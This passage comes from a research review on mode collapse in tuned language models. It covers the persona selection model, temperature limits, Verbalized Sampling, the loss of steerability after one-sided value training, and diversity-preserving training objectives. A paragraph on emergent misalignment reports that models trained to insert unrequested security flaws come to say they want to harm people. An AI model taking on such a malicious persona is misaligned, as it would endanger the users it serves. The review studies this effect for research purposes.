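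The axis also affects what base models write. The researchers extracted it from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, then used it to steer the base versions as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more continuations in the voice of therapists and consultants and fewer in the voice of people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to have built the default character largely from helpful characters the base model could already write.

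This is good evidence that the default moved, but it doesn't show that the rest of the range survived intact. The main directions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. However, the researchers found the base model's directions by having it process text that the tuned model had written, which shows only that the base model can register the differences between those characters. Which characters it would write itself, and how varied they would be, remains untested by this method. The analysis also left out roles that a tuned model played in fewer than ten answers, so the characters it had lost most completely would be missing from the results.

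Marks and colleagues generalize the idea of a default character into what they call the persona selection model. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and credit janus, among others. Their account differs from the strong reading of the 2022 observation in that the other characters remain available and training can keep changing the Assistant's character.

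Training on insecure code provides evidence that a model simulates a mixture of authors. A model that learns to put security flaws into code without being asked may also start to say that it wants to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. A mixture of authors explains the difference well, because unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author and requested flaws suggest an obedient one.

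The account also explains why a tuned model can behave like a base model outside a chat. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook, apparently because the text no longer looked like something said to the Assistant. They acknowledge that the coin flips are an exception, so tuning also changes some behavior outside the Assistant's turns.

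Further training can also damage the characters a model plays on request, as well as change its default character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on insecure code and had them answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different characters. GPT-4o's share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code also raised it, to 48%. In both cases, the characters gave less consistent answers when asked the same question again. In one Qwen model, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after the insecure training. The models had already been through post-training, so these results don't measure the effect of preference training.

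### Narrow answers from the same author

Even a complete loss of variety in a model's answers doesn't show how many authors it simulates. If a base model answers yes in half its samples, it may be simulating two people with opposite firm views or one person who is undecided. If the tuned model always answers yes, training may have removed the person who answers no or made the undecided person settle on yes. Repeating a question to the same simulated speaker can help separate these cases, but most measurements of variety use a new conversation for each sample.

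In 2022, a commenter raised a similar problem with Xuan's version, asking whether any conversational goal could make 97 the best random number. It is hard to think of one. A small accidental difference in reward, or a single training example with 97 as the reply, would explain the number without any change in the simulated author.

Some training runs collapse even when no choice of author is plausibly involved. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model equally for answering 1 or 2, and it nearly always settled on one of them, though neither number suggests a different speaker. Sinha and colleagues trained a learner on a grid, and it also collapsed, even though it had no language and no characters to simulate.

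## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

A tuned model that writes the same story every time may have lost the ability to write others, or it may still have that ability and rarely use it. Trying to restore the variety can help show which is true. If a different sampling setting or prompt restores it, training can't have erased the missing answers, because neither changes the model. Success with further training is harder to interpret, because the added training might have taught the model those answers again.

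### Raising the temperature

The simplest thing to try is a higher temperature, but janus reports in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that this did not help with the question about bugs. Text-davinci-002 still gave its usual reply at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 its output became nonsense before it departed from that reply.

Janus's explanation was that the gap between the most likely token and all the others was too large. Suppose, for example, that at some point in a text the model has one most likely token, ten plausible alternatives at 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens at one in ten billion each. The table shows how each group's total probability changes as the temperature rises.

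| Tokens | Temperature 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 99% | 93% | 65% | 4% |
| Ten plausible alternatives | 1% | 7% | 17% | 4% |
| 50,000 nonsense tokens | 0.0005% | 0.3% | 18% | 92% |

Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Going from 1 to 1.9 makes each plausible alternative about 17 times as likely, but each nonsense token about 36,000 times as likely. At 1.9, when the model doesn't pick its most likely token, it already picks nonsense half the time. At any temperature, the ten alternatives together get at most about 18% of the probability, whereas a base model might have given each of them 9%.

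In this example, the software could discard the nonsense tokens first. A temperature of 3 would then give the favourite half of the probability and the alternatives the other half. But elsewhere, a token with a probability of 0.1% may be a mistake. Janus pointed out that the second half of a word should have a very high probability, and that reducing it would make the text incoherent. The software would have to identify where the model's confidence was justified, which takes some understanding of the text.

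Janus also noticed that most of the top-ranked alternatives were still reasonable words, even though their probabilities had fallen almost to zero, so tuning had mostly kept sensible words ranked above senseless ones. This is some evidence that the variety was still there, at least in the choice of each word, though a single temperature setting couldn't recover it.

Slocum and colleagues saw similar damage in a model trained with DPO. Its two-sentence stories about a doctor tended to reuse the same name and the same relationship to the patient. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words, such as "felded".

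Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measured precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, and recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model covers. A model that writes random words has high entropy but almost no recall. They proved that very high temperatures reduce both precision and recall when only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable at each point. They estimated that 90% of the probability falls on fewer than 0.1% of tokens at a typical point in a program, and on about 4% in a story.

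They then tested tuned Llama 3.1 models on 165 competition programming problems, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They measured precision as the chance that one attempt succeeds, and recall as the increase in the chance of success with 100 attempts. Raising the temperature at first improved recall little or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall. The same happened with stories. The exception was a simple multiplication task, where recall rose clearly before dropping to zero.

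Verine and colleagues recommend training a model for wide coverage and then lowering the temperature when precision matters. They designed loss functions to widen coverage. With one of them, a small Olmo model's recall on stories rose from 8.9 to 12.6 while its precision stayed at about 81. A larger Llama model's recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9, but its precision fell from 83 to 57. They did not compare models before and after preference training, so they explain the limits of temperature but do not measure what preference training removes.

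One way around these limits is to use two temperatures. *Intent Factored Generation* has the model first write keywords or a short summary at a high temperature, then write the full response at a lower one. This varies the idea without the risk of sampling every word of the final text at a high temperature.

### Asking for several answers

Karouzos and colleagues found that skipping a model's written reasoning mostly didn't restore its variety, but other changes to the prompt do better. *SimpleStrat* (2024) has the model divide the possible answers into groups, then picks a group at random and asks for an answer from it. On one set of questions with many right answers, this raised the share of those answers that GPT-4o found in 100 attempts by about 20 percentage points at every temperature. Raising the temperature alone helped less.

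The best-known method of this kind is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for five responses instead of one, each with a probability.
2. It tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution, or only from responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10.
3. The user keeps all five, or has software choose one, and repeats the request if more are needed.

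Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. It therefore repeats the same joke each time it is asked for one about coffee, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes should contain several, in roughly the proportions the model learned in pretraining.

In one example, a model had to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend who was moving away, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

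Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request across poems, stories and jokes, measured by average embedding distance. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at each stage of training. The base model's variety score for poems was 45.4%. With a direct request, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. So changing the prompt recovered at least part of the variety that seemed to disappear during DPO.

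It is less clear that the probabilities themselves help. A plain request for a list also increases variety, because the model's earlier answers are in its context when it writes the next one. The table compares the three kinds of request, with a judge model's quality scores in brackets.

| Task and model | One response | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, GPT-4.1 | 10.6% (68.6) | 10.6% (65.6) | 15.2% (63.7) |
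| Poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% (60.6) | 17.2% (61.4) | 17.0% (69.7) |
| Poems, o3 | 13.2% (77.0) | 26.8% (76.9) | 26.0% (77.0) |
| Poems, Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4% (48.7) | 24.2% (41.5) | 28.0% (41.5) |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8% (63.0) | 41.8% (59.0) | 49.0% (58.2) |
| Jokes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 17.4% (84.4) | 51.2% (88.0) | 60.2% (84.6) |

In most of these cases the list accounts for much of the gain, and for two of the models the probabilities add nothing to the variety of the poems. Quality sometimes falls. Human raters saw a similar pattern in jokes, scoring variety on a scale from 1 to 4 at 1.83 for single responses, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling. They saw a larger difference between lists and Verbalized Sampling for poems and stories.

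*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about the same as or worse than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the answers within 100 attempts when asked for all of them, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

The variety scores can also overstate variety when a model answers in lists. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses to each creative prompt, five at a time. If a model had written the same five jokes in all six lists, 83% of the pairs would still have been different jokes. Their test on factual questions avoids this by counting distinct right answers. When asked directly 100 times, GPT-4.1 gave 9% of the right answers to questions such as "Name a US state". It gave 61% with lists of twenty and 66% with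 Verbalized Sampling, and nearly all its answers were correct.

### What the stated probabilities mean

Verbalized Sampling would recover the lost distribution, as well as some of the lost answers, if the probabilities a model writes down matched those of its base model. The evidence that they match comes from one question. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, averaged ten trials, and compared the averages with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

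But the web text was a stand-in for the base model, whose probabilities they did not have. A model could also give sensible numbers without access to its earlier distribution, using the fact that California has more people than Wyoming and so probably gets more mentions.

For a poem or a story, the number a model states can't be the probability of the exact text. In the made-up example from earlier, a story had 600 bits of entropy, so a typical one had a probability of about 1 in 2^600. A model that puts 0.08 beside a story is at best estimating how common that kind of story is. Lowering the threshold in the prompt made responses more varied, but the model may simply treat a low threshold as a request for something unusual.

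A test with simulated conversations also gives little reason to rely on the probabilities that models state. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate to a charity, and compared the donations with those of real people. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is zero for identical distributions. The average distance was 0.390 when the model wrote one reply at a time. It fell to 0.246 when the software chose among five candidate replies according to their stated probabilities, and to 0.198 when it ignored the probabilities and chose at random. The comparison is imperfect because in the random version the model also decided how many candidates to write.

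### Changed openings

Verbalized Sampling changes the request, whereas Janus's attractor test edited the early words of the answer to see whether the rest returned to the same ending. None of the later studies discussed in earlier sections repeated this test under controlled conditions. They sampled complete responses to fixed prompts, which shows how often an ending occurs but not whether the model still reaches it after an edit.

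A controlled test would be fairly simple. Researchers could make the same edits to a set of unfinished stories, then have a base model and its tuned version continue the edited and unedited stories many times at temperature 1. They would compare how often each model reached its usual ending with and without the edits. Until someone does this, the claim that tuned models have attractors and base models don't is an observation that still needs testing.

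*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* develops a related idea, that collapse happens because the model's internal activations become confined to a small region as it writes. It argues that methods that only adjust token probabilities can't reliably prevent this, which would fit janus's failure to restore variety by changing the temperature. But a model that keeps producing similar text would probably have similar activations whatever the cause, so confinement alone doesn't show that the text would return to its old ending after an edit.

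### Training towards one side

The most direct way to test whether training erases a perspective is to train a model against it and then ask the model to express it. Dierking and colleagues did this in October 2026, measuring default behaviour and steerability separately.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six value dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They kept back about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

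They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, RLHF to Llama, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. At least GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained, so the experiments show what additional one-sided training does, not what happens to a base model.

At each stage, the researchers measured three things. They first checked which answer the model chose by default. They then told it to answer from each side in turn, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Finally, they tested recognition by describing each side and asking which answer matched it, and again counted a question only if the model was right about both sides.

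With SFT, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates and was below 1% by the end. Its recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The losses were just as large on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

DPO separated the two effects more clearly. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every KL penalty strength tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05. (The paper defines β the other way round.) A model can therefore have an almost completely one-sided default and still take the other side when asked, losing that ability only under stronger training.

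The RLHF runs also show how training amplifies a majority. With a β of 0.001, Llama chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when the simulated raters all agreed, on 93% when a quarter of them disagreed, and still on 70% when they were split 55 to 45. These percentages are less certain than those for SFT, because the trained models often put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters the researchers compared.

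### Can't or won't

A model instructed to take the other side may fail because it can't identify what that side would say, or because it can but doesn't express it. Dierking and colleagues found that when steering failed, recognition had usually failed too, so they attribute most of the loss to the first cause and only a small part to the second.

This test may exaggerate how much information the models had lost. Training had rewarded them for picking the same side on every two-option question. A model that still picked that side because of this training, regardless of the prompt, would fail the recognition test even if it had lost no information about either side.

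The written answers support this suspicion. When Llama had to explain its view in a few sentences, a judge model rated its stance from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was the side the prompt requested. When asked for the side it had been trained against, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. It had become less willing or less able to argue for that side, but on average it still did. By then, it almost never chose that side's answer from a list.

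The researchers then tried to restore recognition directly. After SFT, they trained the twelve Llama models further to identify which answer matched a described view, using both sides of each training question. They never asked the models to adopt a view during this training. The table shows the averages on test questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
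|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in writing (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Most of the recovery came after a few updates, and it extended to work and family questions, which neither round of training had covered. This suggests that one-sided SFT had left much of the models' knowledge of the other side intact. The default stayed on the trained side in most runs, although in one it fell to 35%. Developers may therefore be able to restore steerability without giving up the default they want.

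The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The prompts for the two tasks have similar wording, and recognition training may only have taught the models to attend to the described view again. The training also did some damage, leaving one of the twelve models giving usable written answers only 21% of the time.

A smaller experiment with American survey questions makes the explanation look less general. The two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided SFT lowered Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% but raised its recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%. At least some of that gain must be new learning, since steerability was only 46% before the one-sided SFT.

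### Training that preserves variety

Developers could also change the training objective to preserve more variety. Slocum and colleagues proposed giving the entropy bonus in the KL penalty its own weight. In theory, this works like a temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, so the most preferred response stays the most likely. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way, its stories became more varied, with far fewer non-words than DPO produced at a temperature of 1.4. Quality still fell when they set the entropy weight very high.

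Dierking and colleagues propose controlling the mixture of perspectives directly. The developer specifies a target q, such as half of the answers for each side. Training then maximizes

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀) − γ KL(p‖q),

where the first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective, p is the share of the model's answers that take each perspective, and γ is the weight of the new penalty. The best solution changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, responses keep the relative probabilities they would have under ordinary RLHF.

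In the earlier example with responses A and B, 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, and ordinary RLHF gives A about 98% of the time. With an even target, a γ of 0.1 lowers this to 88%, and a γ of 1 lowers it to 59%. Matching the target exactly would reduce the average reward by about 0.20, which is half the difference in reward between A and B. The model would also stay closer to its starting point, which lowers the KL penalty by 0.06, so the net loss in the RLHF objective is about 0.14. In general, this loss equals β times the KL divergence of the new model from the ordinary RLHF optimum. It is small when raters are nearly indifferent and grows as they prefer one response more strongly.

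The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to rate the stance of each sampled answer. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs. Each run rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target mixture for another. In the first run, the share of default answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side's share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

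Both runs improved on both goals, but there was no matching run without the new penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty reduced reward in practice or how far the stances would have moved without it. The practical version also matches the target only across all relevant questions combined. A model could satisfy it by always giving the individualist answer to half of the questions and the collectivist answer to the rest, in which case someone who repeated one question would see no variety.

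Other researchers train models to vary their answers only when asked. *PRISM* (2026) does this and reports that it prevented a loss of variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. *Forty Shades of Blue* combines its bonus for distinct responses with a short prompt instruction, such as "You are role 3", that gives each response in a group a different numbered role. Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer. The trained model's average score on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points, so the extra variety did not reduce its ability.

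When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave about 18 different answers before this training and 40 after it. A prompting method that uses random strings to vary the answers produced only about 16. The model had almost certainly seen the names of dozens of blues in pretraining, so the new training probably taught it to use names it already knew.
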